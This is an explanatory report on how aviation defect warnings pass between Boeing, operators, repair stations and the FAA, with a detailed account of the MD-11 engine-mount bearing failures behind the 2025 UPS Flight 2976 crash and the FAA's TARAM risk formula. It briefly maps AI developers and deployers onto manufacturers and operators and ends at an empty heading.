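# How Safety Warnings Move Between Manufacturers, Operators and Regulators, and Why Known Hazards Go Unactioned: Aviation and AI

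## Who tells whom when an aircraft design proves defective?

Continuing airworthiness is the work of keeping a type of aircraft safe after it enters service. A design can pass every certification test and still prove defective years later. For example, a part may crack sooner than calculations predicted, or a cockpit setting may change without a pilot touching it. The mechanic or pilot who first finds such a fault has no authority over other aircraft of the same type, so fixing the whole fleet depends on reports reaching engineers and officials, and on notices reaching every company that flies the type. How well this works became a public question after UPS Flight 2976, a Boeing MD-11 freighter, lost its left engine during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025 and crashed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) spent the first day of its May 2026 hearing on these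 reports and notices, following its published agenda, *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff* (2026).

A reporting channel carries safety information from a fixed sender to a fixed recipient. Upward channels carry reports of faults to a manufacturer or regulator. Downward channels carry advice or orders from a manufacturer or regulator to the companies that fly the aircraft. Sideways channels connect peers, such as two airlines that fly the same type of aircraft. Most of the law concerns upward and downward channels, while sideways exchange relies largely on voluntary schemes, some of them confidential.

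### What each party can see and what it can order

The manufacturer is the company that holds the approval for an aircraft's design (in law, the type certificate) and must support the aircraft in service, even if another company first designed it. Boeing counts as the manufacturer of the MD-11 because it bought the designer, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. A manufacturer has the drawings, the stress calculations and reports from customers around the world, so it is well placed to notice that two airlines on different continents have found the same crack. It can recommend a remedy but cannot compel the airlines to adopt it.

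An operator is the airline or cargo carrier that flies and maintains the aircraft. It knows the history of its own fleet but little about anyone else's. It can ground its aircraft or inspect them more often than the approved schedule requires, but people disagree about how much extra inspection to expect of it. Greg Raiff, who owns several maintenance companies and runs a fleet, argued in WTOP News' *NTSB* (2026) that individual airlines should not reinvent a manufacturer's inspection programme. According to Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026), Boeing told the NTSB in a filing that operators are responsible for maintaining their fleets, and that its planning documents and manuals are recommendations from which operators build their own programmes.

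Operators often hire a repair station, a certified maintenance firm, for heavy work. Its mechanics see the aircraft's parts first-hand, but their authority covers only the aircraft they are working on. That aircraft cannot fly again after maintenance until the airline or the repair station has prepared an airworthiness release or a log entry. The mechanics may know nothing about what the manufacturer has told the airline. Speaking to investigators about a 2011 Boeing service letter on the engine mount, a mechanic at the firm that maintained UPS's MD-11s said, "I have never heard of that until now" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

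The regulator approves aircraft designs and can order manufacturers and airlines to act, including by grounding an entire aircraft type. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA); in the EU, it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The regulator relies on the reports it receives, and it does not see letters between an airline and a manufacturer unless one of them passes them on. The investigator, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), usually becomes involved after an accident. It can then compare the records of all the other parties, find causes and recommend changes, but it cannot order any.

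### One cracked bracket, from the hangar to a binding order

Suppose a mechanic at a repair station finds a crack in a bracket inside a wing and reports it to the airline's engineering department. An engineer there finds that the crack is longer than the manufacturer's repair manual allows. The airline sends the FAA a service difficulty report, the standard form for notifying the agency of a defect. It also contacts the manufacturer, because it needs an approved repair before the aircraft can leave the hangar. The manufacturer's repair engineers send instructions, the mechanic fits a new bracket, and the aircraft returns to service. With the aircraft repaired, the matter could easily end there.

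For the warning to go further, someone at the manufacturer has to treat the crack as a problem that could affect the fleet, and the repair engineers must pass the case to colleagues who review safety. At Boeing, the case then enters the continued operational safety programme, the agreed process by which the company reviews in-service events and reports them to the FAA. An internal board decides whether the crack is a safety-of-flight condition, meaning a fault that could endanger an aircraft in flight. If the board decides it is, the manufacturer informs the FAA and writes urgently to every operator of the type. Otherwise, operators may receive a milder notice or none.

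Each operator's engineers then read the notice and decide whether to change their own maintenance programme. According to Sassofia, an aviation training firm, a competent person must do this review, and the operator must record and sign for the outcome. If the engineers decide on a change, they issue new work instructions to their repair stations. Otherwise, the mechanics who next open up a wing may never learn that the notice existed.

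Meanwhile, the FAA's engineers use their own method to assess the risk and consider whether the unsafe condition is likely to exist or develop on other aircraft of the same design. Few cases lead to an airworthiness directive, which is a legally binding order to inspect, modify or stop flying a type. According to Brian Knaup, who manages the FAA branch concerned, Boeing submits about 4,000 reports a year under its programme, the agency classes about half as potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 of those lead to directives (Aviation Week, *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues*, 2026). The FAA normally publishes a proposal, takes comments from airlines, pilots and the public, and then issues the final directive, although it can skip the consultation if it finds good cause. Operators then turn the directive into work instructions for their mechanics.

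The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026) shows how long a manufacturer's bulletin can take to become mandatory. On some Boeing 787s, the altitude selected on an autopilot control panel had changed without any command from the crew, a fault that could lead to a collision with the ground or another aircraft. Boeing issued a bulletin with instructions for replacing the panel on 22 April 2025. The FAA published its proposal on 17 November 2025 and allowed 45 days for comment. Its order took effect on 20 July 2026, almost fifteen months after the bulletin. The order requires operators of 163 aircraft on the US register to do the work in Boeing's bulletin, at a cost of up to $405,170 per aircraft. Boeing had counted its recommended compliance time from the date of the bulletin, but the FAA counts from the date of its own order, so an American airline that had not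 acted on the bulletin in those months had not violated the directive.

### The documents that travel downward

The table sets out the main notices an operator may receive, roughly in order of force.

| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds | What urgency it signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service letter | Manufacturer | Nobody | Usually low: information, or a suggested change of practice |
| Multi-operator message | Manufacturer | Nobody by itself | Variable, and sometimes high: a quick message to all operators of a type |
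| Service bulletin | Manufacturer | Nobody, unless a regulator orders it | Moderate: a recommended inspection or modification, with instructions |
| Alert service bulletin | Manufacturer | Nobody, unless a regulator orders it | High: the manufacturer regards the matter as one of safety |
| Special airworthiness information bulletin | FAA | Nobody | A concern for which the FAA has not found an order justified |
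| Airworthiness directive | Regulator | Every operator of the listed aircraft under that regulator's authority | An unsafe condition, with a deadline for correcting it |

Of these documents, only the directive is an order. The others differ in how seriously readers are expected to take them. The manufacturer decides this for its own documents, so an operator can infer a good deal from the type it chooses. SKYbrary's *Service Bulletin (SB)* (2024), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, explains that a manufacturer uses an alert service bulletin when it judges a modification to be a matter of safety rather than just a product improvement, and that a directive usually follows. A Boeing service letter conveys much less urgency. Sassofia notes that such letters also announce new spare parts and coming changes to production aircraft, and that they do not contain detailed procedures for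 inspection or repair. An airline engineer who receives a defect warning in a service letter therefore sees it in the same format as routine supply news, which is one reason Boeing's choice of service letters for the MD-11 engine mount later drew so much attention.

The multi-operator message is harder to classify. In a case described by the journalist Richard Schuurman, an airline found a bolt missing from the rudder controls during routine maintenance and told both Boeing and its regulator. After consulting the FAA, Boeing sent a multi-operator message to operators of the 737 MAX, with inspections due within two weeks. Such a message can also contribute to an order. The EASA (2024) entry for one FAA directive lists a Boeing multi-operator message of 13 September 2024 among its supporting publications.

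A manufacturer's bulletin can be mandatory for airlines in one country and only advisory in another. In a working paper, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, observed that countries often make these bulletins mandatory in their own regulations, even when the country responsible for the design has not.

### The legal duties to report upward

American airlines have had to report defects since 1964. The FAA's current rule, *Service difficulty reports* (section 121.703 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 14 CFR), lists seventeen kinds of failure, malfunction or defect, from fires in flight to faulty emergency exits. Two of them could cover the imaginary bracket: structure that requires major repair, and cracks larger than the maximum acceptable to the manufacturer or the FAA. The manufacturer's own repair limits can therefore determine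 which defects an airline must report. An airline must also report anything else that, in its opinion, has endangered or may endanger safe operation.

The airline reports its findings in 24-hour periods that start at 9 a.m., and it has 96 hours after each period ends to submit the reports, with some extra time around weekends and holidays. It may not hold back a report because information is missing, and it must send a supplement when it learns more. Repair stations also have reporting duties, as a notice on the FAA's *Service Difficulty Report* form confirms. *FAA Issues InFO on Service Difficulty Reports*, from the repair stations' trade association, ARSA, points out that section 121.703 does not specifically address defects found during scheduled maintenance lasting more than 72 hours. The FAA issued guidance on reporting such defects in 2012.

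Manufacturers come under a different section, 14 CFR 21.3, which the FAA adopted in 1970. It lists thirteen occurrences, including engine failure, brake failure and a significant defect in primary structure from causes such as fatigue or corrosion. A manufacturer must report any defect that it determines has resulted in one of these occurrences. It must also report a defect that could result in one, once the faulty product has left its quality system. The report is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer's determination, the shortest deadline in this group of rules. But Section 21.3 sets no time limit for making that determination, so a manufacturer could analyze a defect for a year and still meet the deadline.

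Under the FAA's checklist for companies, *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* (2022), the manufacturer itself determines whether events "need to be reported". It need not report an occurrence that it attributes to improper maintenance, or one that somebody else has already reported to the FAA. Under the FAA's *Manufacturers Reporting Failures, Malfunctions, or Defects* (2010), the reporting requirement does not apply to foreign manufacturers, and the agency relies on their home authorities to keep it informed.

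The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) puts airlines, manufacturers and maintenance firms under one law and extends the reporting duty to individual staff. The duty covers occurrences that may represent a significant risk to aviation safety and belong to a listed category. The list is in a companion regulation of 2015, according to EASA's guidance. A pilot or mechanic must report an occurrence within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, normally to the employer. The employer must then report it to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Because both periods start with awareness, a European company cannot postpone its deadline by prolonging its analysis, whereas section 21.3 allows this.

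Governments also have duties to one another, because an aircraft designed in one country is often registered in another. ICAO's *Annex 8* (2022) sets the international standards for airworthiness and divides the work between the State of Design, which oversees the company responsible for the design, and the State of Registry, where the aircraft is registered. For a Boeing aircraft on the US register, both are the United States. The State of Design must pass on any generally applicable information it has found necessary for the aircraft's continuing airworthiness and safe operation. For aeroplanes over 5,700 kilograms, the State of Registry needs a system for reporting faults and defects to the organisation responsible for the design, according to Sofema Online's *ICAO Annex 8 State Responsibilities Related to Design & Production*.

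### Two reports that nobody has to compare

The airline in the example wrote to the FAA because the law required it, and to the manufacturer because it needed a repair to get its aircraft back in service. Section 121.703 requires an airline to report to the FAA but not to the manufacturer. An airline can therefore comply fully without telling the manufacturer, or ask the manufacturer for a repair and forget to tell the FAA.

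Aviation Week counted ten earlier failures of the MD-11's engine-mount bearing that NTSB investigators had found in service records. Boeing had received reports of seven and the FAA of four. Only two of the ten had been reported to both, and one had been reported to neither.

Neither section 121.703 nor section 21.3 requires anyone to match the two sets of reports, though the rules do link them loosely. The airline's report must state what happened to the part, which may be that the airline sent it to the manufacturer. If a service difficulty report shows that a product is unsafe because of a design or manufacturing defect, the FAA can require the production approval holder to submit the results of its investigation and, where a correction is necessary, the data for drafting a directive. But someone at the FAA must first recognise the defect in the report. The exception for occurrences that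 others have reported makes comparison harder, because it spares the FAA a duplicate report but also deprives it of the manufacturer's account of the same event. Annex 8 calls for a system that transmits defect information to the design organisation, which would help, but someone would still have to check that information against what the organisation already holds.

Even a diligent FAA analyst would struggle to do the matching by hand. According to AVweb's NTSB coverage, witnesses at the hearing described service difficulty reports with inconsistent part names and codes. FAA staff acknowledged that sparse or uneven entries limit what trend searches can find.

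In artificial intelligence (AI), the nearest counterpart to the manufacturer is the developer, the organisation that trains and supplies an AI model. The counterpart to the operator is the deployer, an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work.

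## What happened to the warnings about the MD-11 engine mount?

Each of the MD-11's two wing engines hangs from a pylon, which is attached to the wing by a forward mount, a thrust link and an aft mount. Between 2002 and 2022, airlines and their maintenance firms found failed bearings ten times in the aft mounts of other MD-11s. Boeing wrote to operators about the problem in 2008 and 2011, and the FAA received reports of its own. But the FAA didn't order any work on the bearings until after Flight 2976 crashed.

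### How a cracked collar overloads the mount

The aft mount consists of two metal fittings bolted together. Each has a lug, a thick loop of metal, and the two lugs stand one behind the other with their holes in line. A spherical bearing, made up of a ball inside a steel collar called the race, fits inside both holes. A bolt through the ball connects the assembly to a bracket under the wing. The bearing lets the joint flex slightly as the loads on it change.

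The original race was weak at the grease groove around its inner surface. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* (January 2026) reports that investigators found the race from Flight 2976's left pylon in two pieces. Fatigue cracks, which grow a little each time a part takes a load, had started at the edge of the groove around the entire circumference. They covered about 75% of the fracture surface, and the rest had broken from overstress.

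When a race splits like this, its two halves can slide out of the lugs, one forward and one aft, which engineers call migration. An inspector can see it because the race sticks out instead of lying flush with the lugs. The greater danger is that a broken race no longer spreads the engine's load evenly across the lugs, so they can bend or crack. AVweb's report on the May 2026 hearing describes an animation shown by NTSB staff in which the race cracked, the lugs cracked and broke, and the engine and pylon came away from the wing. The board has not yet adopted a probable cause.

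### A bent lug in 2002 and a cracked one in 2007

Boeing received its first report of a failed bearing from an unidentified operator in July 2002. The aircraft had flown 8,515 cycles (a cycle is one take-off and landing). The race had broken in half and the forward lug had bent, leaving a gap of 0.032 inches (0.8 millimetres) between the tops of the two lugs. According to Aviation Week, Boeing recommended replacing the bearing immediately and the entire bulkhead, meaning the aft mount, at the next heavy maintenance visit. Investigators found no evidence that Boeing reviewed the event under its continued operational safety process. The company does not have the analysis it did at the time.

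The bent lug mattered more than the broken bearing. While McDonnell Douglas was developing the MD-11, its pylon supplier, Rohr, classified the lugs as principal structural elements, parts whose failure could be catastrophic for the aircraft. Rohr did not put the bearing in that class. AVweb's *Guest Post*, by Teresa Konopka, a safety engineer who has worked at Boeing, puts the lugs in the lower class along with the bearing, but that is hard to reconcile with the special inspection limit that applied to them. So in 2002 the bearing, though ranked as less critical, had damaged a critical lug, and anyone who assessed the bearing by itself would have missed this.

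In August 2007, FedEx sent the FAA a service difficulty report about another fractured race, on an aircraft that had flown 8,663 cycles. Boeing approved the bearing's replacement as a major repair, but investigators found no evidence that Boeing knew the original had broken. A month later, a maintenance firm found a fractured race and a cracked lug on a different operator's MD-11, which had flown only 6,058 cycles. The crack was too large to smooth out, so Boeing recommended a new bulkhead.

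This time Boeing opened a safety case. It told the FAA that its internal review board had found the problem "not a safety issue", because a failed bearing would not cause the lug joint to fail. The board relied on an analysis in which a lug crack barely grew, on the assumption that if one lug failed, the other would hold the engine, and on visual inspections. Airlines were to do a general inspection every 60 months and a detailed one every 60 months, staggered so that trained mechanics would look at the mount every 30 months.

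The design shows a weakness in the assumption about the second lug. Both lugs hold the same race, so a broken race can overload both, and the second lug is not an independent backup. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* records fatigue cracks in both lugs from Flight 2976's left pylon.

The FAA may also have judged the 2007 case without knowing that the lug had actually cracked. Melanie Violette, an FAA adviser on continued operational safety, testified that information about the crack had not entered the reporting process, and that the determination might have been different if it had. Boeing's explanation to the agency did refer to a lug crack analysis. But engineers often calculate how an assumed crack would grow, so an FAA reader might not have realised that a mechanic had found a real one.

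### The letters of 2008 and 2011

Boeing redesigned the bearing and removed the groove. In May 2008 it sent operators a service letter recommending the new part and changes to their MD-11 manuals. The letter described only the September 2007 incident and did not mention the cracked lug. Boeing stated in the letter that current inspections were sufficient to detect a complete failure of the race. UPS evaluated the letter and concluded that it did not need to act.

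Within nine months, Boeing had received three more reports. One concerned a UPS aircraft, and Boeing reviewed it as an extension of the 2007 case instead of opening a new one, as its agreement with the FAA then allowed. Aviation Week notes that similar events would now produce several cases, which could prompt the FAA to start its own review. Another of the three described deformed lugs with a gap of 0.027 inches between them. An eddy current test, which uses induced electric currents to detect cracks in metal, found none.

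Boeing had now seen lug damage on three aircraft: a bent lug in 2002, a cracked one in 2007 and the deformed pair. It updated its service letter on 7 February 2011, again without mentioning lug damage. According to the NTSB's summary, Boeing told operators about four race failures on three aircraft and said that such a failure would not result in a safety-of-flight condition. It had added a check for migration to the maintenance manual, to be done during the existing inspections of the aft mount, normally every 60 months. Boeing recommended replacing unserviceable bearings with the redesigned type but did not prohibit the old one, so an airline could replace a broken grooved race with another that had the same groove.

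The list of four failures also seems to have been incomplete. By early 2009 Boeing had received at least five reports, counting the one from 2002.

NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety* (2026) reports that Boeing's letters recommended more frequent bearing inspections. The NTSB's summary describes something weaker, an additional item to check during existing inspections. The difference affects how much UPS can be blamed for again deciding to do nothing after reading the 2011 letter. UPS already knew from its own aircraft that a race could fracture, but neither letter gave it any reason to think that a fractured race could damage the lugs. David Springer, the UPS executive responsible for engineering, testified that Boeing's letters had made the problem sound "almost benign".

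Boeing's judgement also conflicted with an older one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA investigator, said a 1980 McDonnell Douglas bulletin had described failure of the race as a safety-of-flight condition. The MD-11 did not yet exist, so the bulletin must have concerned the DC-10, from which McDonnell Douglas later developed the MD-11. It is unclear whether anyone at Boeing consulted the bulletin in 2007.

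### Ten failures and who heard about them

The table combines the damage and reporting history from Aviation Week with the dates and cycle counts from AVweb's guest post. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

| Date | Flight cycles | Damage found | Who was told |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | 8,515 | Race broken in half, forward lug bent | Boeing |
| August 2007 (FedEx) | 8,663 | Race fractured | FAA |
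| September 2007 | 6,058 | Race fractured, lug cracked | Boeing, which sent the FAA a safety case |
| Three reports between May 2008 and February 2009 | 11,172 (October 2008) and 13,650 (February 2009); third — | Bearing failures, one with deformed lugs | Boeing; it added the UPS event to the 2007 case |
| 2017 | — | Lug deformed | Boeing |
| Two FedEx aircraft, June 2020 or later | — | Race fractured | Boeing, the FAA or both |
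| December 2022 (FedEx) | — | Race fractured | Neither |

Boeing had reports of seven failures and the FAA had reports of four, but only two failures were reported to both. That left five known only to Boeing and two known only to the FAA. The two reported to both may be the two events covered by Boeing's 2007 safety case, because that was the only case Boeing filed for the whole series.

Some press accounts give nine earlier reports instead of ten. According to AVweb's hearing report, NTSB staff had identified nine operator reports that covered ten instances of a fractured and migrated race. One report may have covered two failures on the same aircraft, since Boeing's 2011 letter listed four failures on three aircraft. The nine reports must also include airlines' internal records, because FedEx told neither Boeing nor the FAA about the December 2022 failure. AVweb also writes that Boeing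 formally reviewed two of the reports, which agrees with Aviation Week's account of a single case covering two events. NTD places all ten discoveries in the 15 years before the crash, but the first came 23 years before it.

### The first close inspection of the lugs moves back

Besides visual inspections, the lugs needed a special detailed inspection using nondestructive testing, which can reveal cracks that a mechanic would not see. The first was due when an aircraft reached 19,900 cycles. In 2014 (2015 according to Konopka's post), Boeing asked the FAA to raise this threshold to 29,260 cycles, as part of a package covering 104 principal structural elements on the MD-11. Funk (2026) explains in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* that the change would let airlines combine more of their major maintenance tasks and keep aircraft out of service for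 less time.

Boeing justified the new figure with a fatigue-life calculation based on certification data. When the FAA reviews such requests, it relies heavily on the applicant's analysis, which is supposed to take account of experience in service, including the reports Boeing makes under its continued operational safety programme. Boeing had made only one such report about the bearing, in which it concluded that the failure was harmless. Its decisions about which events to review therefore affected the evidence the FAA had when it approved the request years later.

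At the hearing, NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy pointed out that the failures occurred well before 19,900 cycles, and said that "seemingly no one looked at these in-service failures". The dated failures occurred between 6,058 and 13,650 cycles. Funk writes that Boeing asked for the extension after it received reports of seven flaws. But seven is Boeing's total for the whole period in Aviation Week's account, and at least one of those reports arrived in 2017. The table supports five reports before the application, which is still a poor basis for delaying inspections.

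The accident aircraft had flown 21,043 cycles. Under the old threshold, mechanics would have had to test its lugs 1,143 cycles before the crash, but under the new one the inspection was still more than 8,000 cycles away. (The NTSB's preliminary report gives the due point as 29,200 cycles, while press accounts give 29,260.) Whether the earlier inspection would have saved the aircraft depends on when its lug cracks formed and how fast they grew. Even the old threshold was too late for every dated failure in the table, so refusing the extension would not have solved the problem for the fleet.

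### Flight 2976

On 4 November 2025, as a UPS MD-11 bound for Hawaii raised its nose to take off from Louisville, its left engine and pylon separated from the wing and passed over the fuselage in flames. The aircraft climbed to about 30 feet, struck the roof of a UPS warehouse and crashed into a storage yard and two other buildings. The crash killed all three pilots and 12 people on the ground, one of whom died of their injuries 51 days later.

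In its preliminary report, the NTSB listed one similar accident. In 1979, American Airlines Flight 191, a DC-10, lost its left engine and pylon during take-off from Chicago. The crash killed 273 people.

Maintenance records for the UPS aircraft show that practice had moved far from the assumptions behind Boeing's 2007 assessment. UPS's programme required general and detailed visual inspections of the aft mount every 72 months, not every 60. Mechanics had last completed both on 28 October 2021, instead of alternating them so that one fell halfway through the interval. Neither was due again until October 2027. Even at 60-month intervals, the next inspections would have fallen in October 2026, almost a year after the crash. Only the alternating pattern that Boeing had described to the FAA would have led to another inspection before the crash, around April 2024. That inspection would have helped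 only if the race had already migrated by then.

Mechanics lubricated the pylon's thrust links and spherical bearings on 18 October 2025, 17 days before the accident, but this work was not an inspection for broken or displaced races.

### What Boeing, UPS, the repair station and the FAA say

Boeing's witnesses acknowledged the company's central mistake, which was not realising that a failed bearing could lead to the lugs breaking. Scott Hirsch, a senior director of fleet operations, could not explain why earlier staff had sent only some of the incidents for safety review, but testified that Boeing would report all of them today. Boeing also maintains, in the filing described earlier, that operators build and remain responsible for their own maintenance programmes. Years before the crash, it had given operators a redesigned bearing and a written check for migration. But it had also told them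 that the failure did not endanger flight and that existing inspections were adequate, which left airlines with little reason to spend time on the new bearing or the check.

UPS argues that it relied on this assurance. It also points to a gap between Boeing's aircraft maintenance manual, which explains how to carry out tasks, and its maintenance planning document, which sets out which tasks an airline should schedule and how often. Funk reports that UPS told the NTSB that Boeing had put the enhanced inspection procedure in the manual but had never added it to the federally approved maintenance schedule. An airline that built its programme from the schedule would therefore find no new task there.

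The letters support UPS's claim that Boeing never told it about damage to the lugs. Shannon Deckard, UPS's director of quality assurance, testified that such information would have heightened the airline's concerns. The letters do not explain why UPS left the migration check out of its programme. Boeing had described the check to operators in 2011, UPS had seen a fractured race on one of its aircraft, and it was free to require more than the planning document did. UPS's decision is understandable if one accepts the safety-of-flight judgement, but the airline had enough information to question it, or at least to ask what a broken race did to the parts around it.

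ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, the repair station that carried out the 2021 inspections, says it followed UPS's instructions. Chris Hentz, a vice president there, told the NTSB that UPS had required mechanics to check for corrosion but not for signs of bearing failure. This is consistent with UPS's admission that it had made no changes to its programme. Hentz also pointed out a contradiction in a Boeing letter, in which Boeing called its inspection requirements for the aft mount sufficient but also wrote that changes to the bearing inspection "were warranted". One of the station's mechanics, whose instructions did not mention the 2011 letter, had never heard of it.

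According to the 2011 letter, Boeing had already added the migration check to the maintenance manual. The repair station's mechanics should have found the check if UPS's instructions sent them to that part of the manual. In January 2026 the NTSB said it was still examining how Boeing had incorporated the check into its manuals and planning documents, and how UPS had used the letter in its programme.

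Like Boeing, FAA officials admitted that they had misunderstood the failure. Violette testified that the agency had expected the failure of one lug to be easy to detect, with the other lug carrying the load in the meantime. The officials also defended the agency's failure to spot a pattern. According to NTD, they testified that four reports spread over years would not have been enough to demonstrate a trend. NTSB member Tom Chapman said that operators should have reported all ten failures to the FAA.

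The FAA has a reasonable point about frequency. Its database receives reports on every kind of defect from every American airline, and four similar entries over more than a decade would be hard to notice. Inconsistent part names and codes made them even harder to find. One airline might file a broken race under the bearing, another under the pylon and a third under the repair to the bulkhead, and a search for any one of these terms would miss the other two reports. But a single confirmed crack in a principal structural element should have raised questions about the design, however few reports there were, and Boeing had such a crack in September 2007. The FAA's argument explains why a statistical search would have failed, but it does not excuse the weaknesses in the 2007 safety case and in the later review of inspection thresholds.

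Boeing could have searched the FAA's database for failures that airlines had not reported to it directly. Air Data News reports that Boeing had not done so routinely because of concerns about the data's quality. A search might have found the FedEx report of August 2007, a month before the cracked lug. Boeing told the hearing that it was now working with regulators on improvements.

Guzzetti thinks all four organisations contributed to the accident, and the record so far supports him. Boeing's omission of lug damage from its letters probably had the widest effect, because every MD-11 operator received the same incomplete account. UPS, its repair station and the FAA each then had some chance to notice the problem themselves, but they had less information than Boeing.

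### Grounding, repair and the open investigation

UPS grounded its MD-11s on Boeing's recommendation on 7 November 2025, three days after the crash. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that prohibited further flights until operators had inspected the aircraft and made any necessary corrections using an FAA-approved method. On 14 November, it replaced the directive with one that also covered the DC-10 series, because its design is similar.

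Lee (2026), in *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs*, reports that inspections soon after the crash found migrated bearing races on three of UPS's 26 other MD-11s. Inspectors found another on a DC-10. By comparison, there were ten known failures on all other MD-11s over the previous two decades. Some of the races may have moved since their last routine inspection, but the findings still make it hard to accept Boeing's 2008 statement that existing inspections were sufficient. They also suggest that the ten known failures were not the only ones.

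UPS retired its MD-11s at the end of 2025. FedEx returned its own to service on 10 May 2026, after the FAA approved a plan from Boeing. Operators must fit new spherical bearings, inspect the mounts more often and replace the bearings every 4,000 cycles. The lowest cycle count among the dated failures is 6,058, so the new limit leaves a margin of about 2,000 cycles if that aircraft still had its original bearing when the race broke.

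The NTSB issued no findings or recommendations at the fact-finding hearing on 19 and 20 May, but it released more than 2,000 pages of documents in its public docket for the investigation, DCA26MA024. It added written submissions from the parties on 1 July. In its submission, UPS argued that the crash was inevitable once the pylon had separated. NTSB investigators had set out in January to study the same question, including why the aircraft gained so little height after losing the engine and how the separation affected its handling.

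Funk reported in July that the final report might appear in late 2026 or early 2027. The investigation was still open on the first anniversary of the crash, according to LEX18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15*. The NTSB had not published a probable cause by late November.

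## When does a manufacturer's advice become a regulator's order?

The FAA could have ordered airlines to replace the MD-11's grooved bearings at any time after 2007. But it had accepted Boeing's judgement that a broken bearing did not endanger the aircraft, so it saw no unsafe condition, and Boeing's letters remained advice. In the FAA's process, such a judgement can outweigh many reports, and the agency's risk formula shows most clearly why.

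### From 4,000 reports to fewer than 100 orders

According to Aviation Week's account of the May 2026 hearing, Boeing submits roughly 4,000 reports each year, or about eleven a day. The FAA classes half of them as potential safety issues, and only one in every 20 to 40 of those leads to an airworthiness directive.

This low share doesn't prove neglect, because several reports may describe the same fault and many potential issues turn out to be minor once an engineer studies them. The FAA also keeps the reports and searches them for trends across fleets. But the figures include only what Boeing chose to submit, which for the MD-11 bearing was a single case.

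Regulators have relied on manufacturers' staff for about a century. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, testified to Congress that an early aviation law let the Secretary of Commerce accept reports from qualified employees of manufacturers.

The FAA calls its screening process Monitor Safety/Analyze Data. An FAA engineer can start from a manufacturer's report, a service difficulty report, an air traffic control report or the findings of an accident investigation. The engineer defines the fault and traces the chain of events that could lead from it to an accident. For large aircraft, the engineer then estimates the risk with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) and compares the result with guideline figures. An internal panel, the Corrective Action Review Board, considers the estimate along with other evidence and decides whether the FAA should act. If it favours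 a directive, the engineers calculate how long airlines can safely take to comply.

### The fleet-risk formula

The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, in its 2025 draft, gives this formula for faults that occur at a constant rate:

**Fleet risk = F × U × T × Σ × CP × FIR**

The table defines each factor and gives a value for an invented fleet.

| Factor | Meaning | Invented example |
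|---|---|---|
| F, frequency | How often the fault occurs per flight hour | 1 per million hours |
| U, utilisation | Average flying time per aircraft | 3,000 hours a year |
| T, time | Period over which the engineer calculates the risk | 10 years |
| Σ, number of aircraft | Size of the affected fleet | 200 |
| CP, conditional probability | Chance that the fault leads to a particular unsafe outcome, here an accident | 10% |
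| FIR, fatal injury ratio | Chance that each person exposed to the outcome dies | 1, meaning everyone aboard |

The 200 aircraft will fly 6 million hours in ten years, so the fault should occur six times. If it has a 10% chance of causing an accident each time, the expected number of accidents is 0.6, but if the chance is 0.1%, the expected number is 0.006. Only the engineer's estimate of that chance differs between the two calculations.

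The FAA calls the result "weighted events" because the last factor gives less weight to accidents that most people would survive. To express the risk in deaths, the engineer also multiplies by the number of people exposed. The draft's guideline is 3 deaths for aircraft with at least 150 people exposed, and 0.02 weighted events for aircraft with fewer. If the invented aircraft carry 100 people each, the first estimate is thirty times the guideline, while the second is less than a third of it and would probably not lead to an order.

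The same estimate determines how urgently the FAA acts. At 0.6 accidents in ten years, the fleet would accumulate a risk of 0.02 in four months. The agency uses that period as a guide to how long it, the manufacturer and the airlines have to put a remedy in place. The handbook also has a guideline for the risk to an individual, which is one fatal injury in 10 million flight hours. The individual risk in the first version of the example equals that guideline, and in the second it is a hundred times lower.

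Missing reports also distort the calculation, but usually by less. An engineer who calculated the MD-11 bearing's failure rate from the four of ten cases reported to the FAA would have got a rate too low by a factor of 2.5. Using 0.1% for the conditional probability when the true value is 10% makes the answer too low by a factor of 100. If the engineer sets that probability to zero, the result stays at zero however many failures airlines report.

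Boeing's 2007 judgement about the bearing was close to an estimate of zero. In everyday language it was a judgement of severity, although TARAM uses that word only for the number or proportion of people killed. The previous TARAM handbook dates from 2011, so Boeing and the FAA may not have run this calculation in 2007, but the judgement had the same effect, because a failure that cannot break the lugs is harmless however often it happens.

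The handbook requires comparing an estimate with the historical record, but this might not have exposed the mistake, because a short run of harmless failures is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. None of the ten earlier failures caused a crash, but even if each had had a one-in-ten chance of causing one, there would have been about a 35% chance of no crashes.

Fatigue cracks need a different version of the formula because parts become more likely to fail as they age. The engineer first estimates how many aircraft will develop the defect, often with the Weibull distribution:

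**Share failed by age t = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β]**

Here η is the age by which about 63% of parts have failed, and β determines how steeply failures increase with age. With invented values of 20,000 flights for η and 3 for β, about 1.6% of parts would fail by 5,000 flights and 12% by 10,000. The engineer multiplies the expected number of defective aircraft by the chance that nobody notices the defect in time, then by the conditional probability and fatal injury ratio as before.

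According to the handbook, the chance of missing a structural crack is generally very small. That assumption would have been optimistic for the MD-11, given that inspectors found displaced bearing races soon after the Louisville crash. The handbook also defines exposed occupants as passengers and crew, so the factor for people exposed would have covered the three pilots killed on Flight 2976 but not the 12 people killed on the ground.

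An FAA risk estimate above the guideline doesn't automatically lead to a directive. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* says the agency must at least issue a directive when the figure exceeds 0.02. But the 2025 draft says its guidelines neither limit nor compel action, and an FAA draft policy statement on the method treats the risk figure as one of several factors.

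### An outside review of the method

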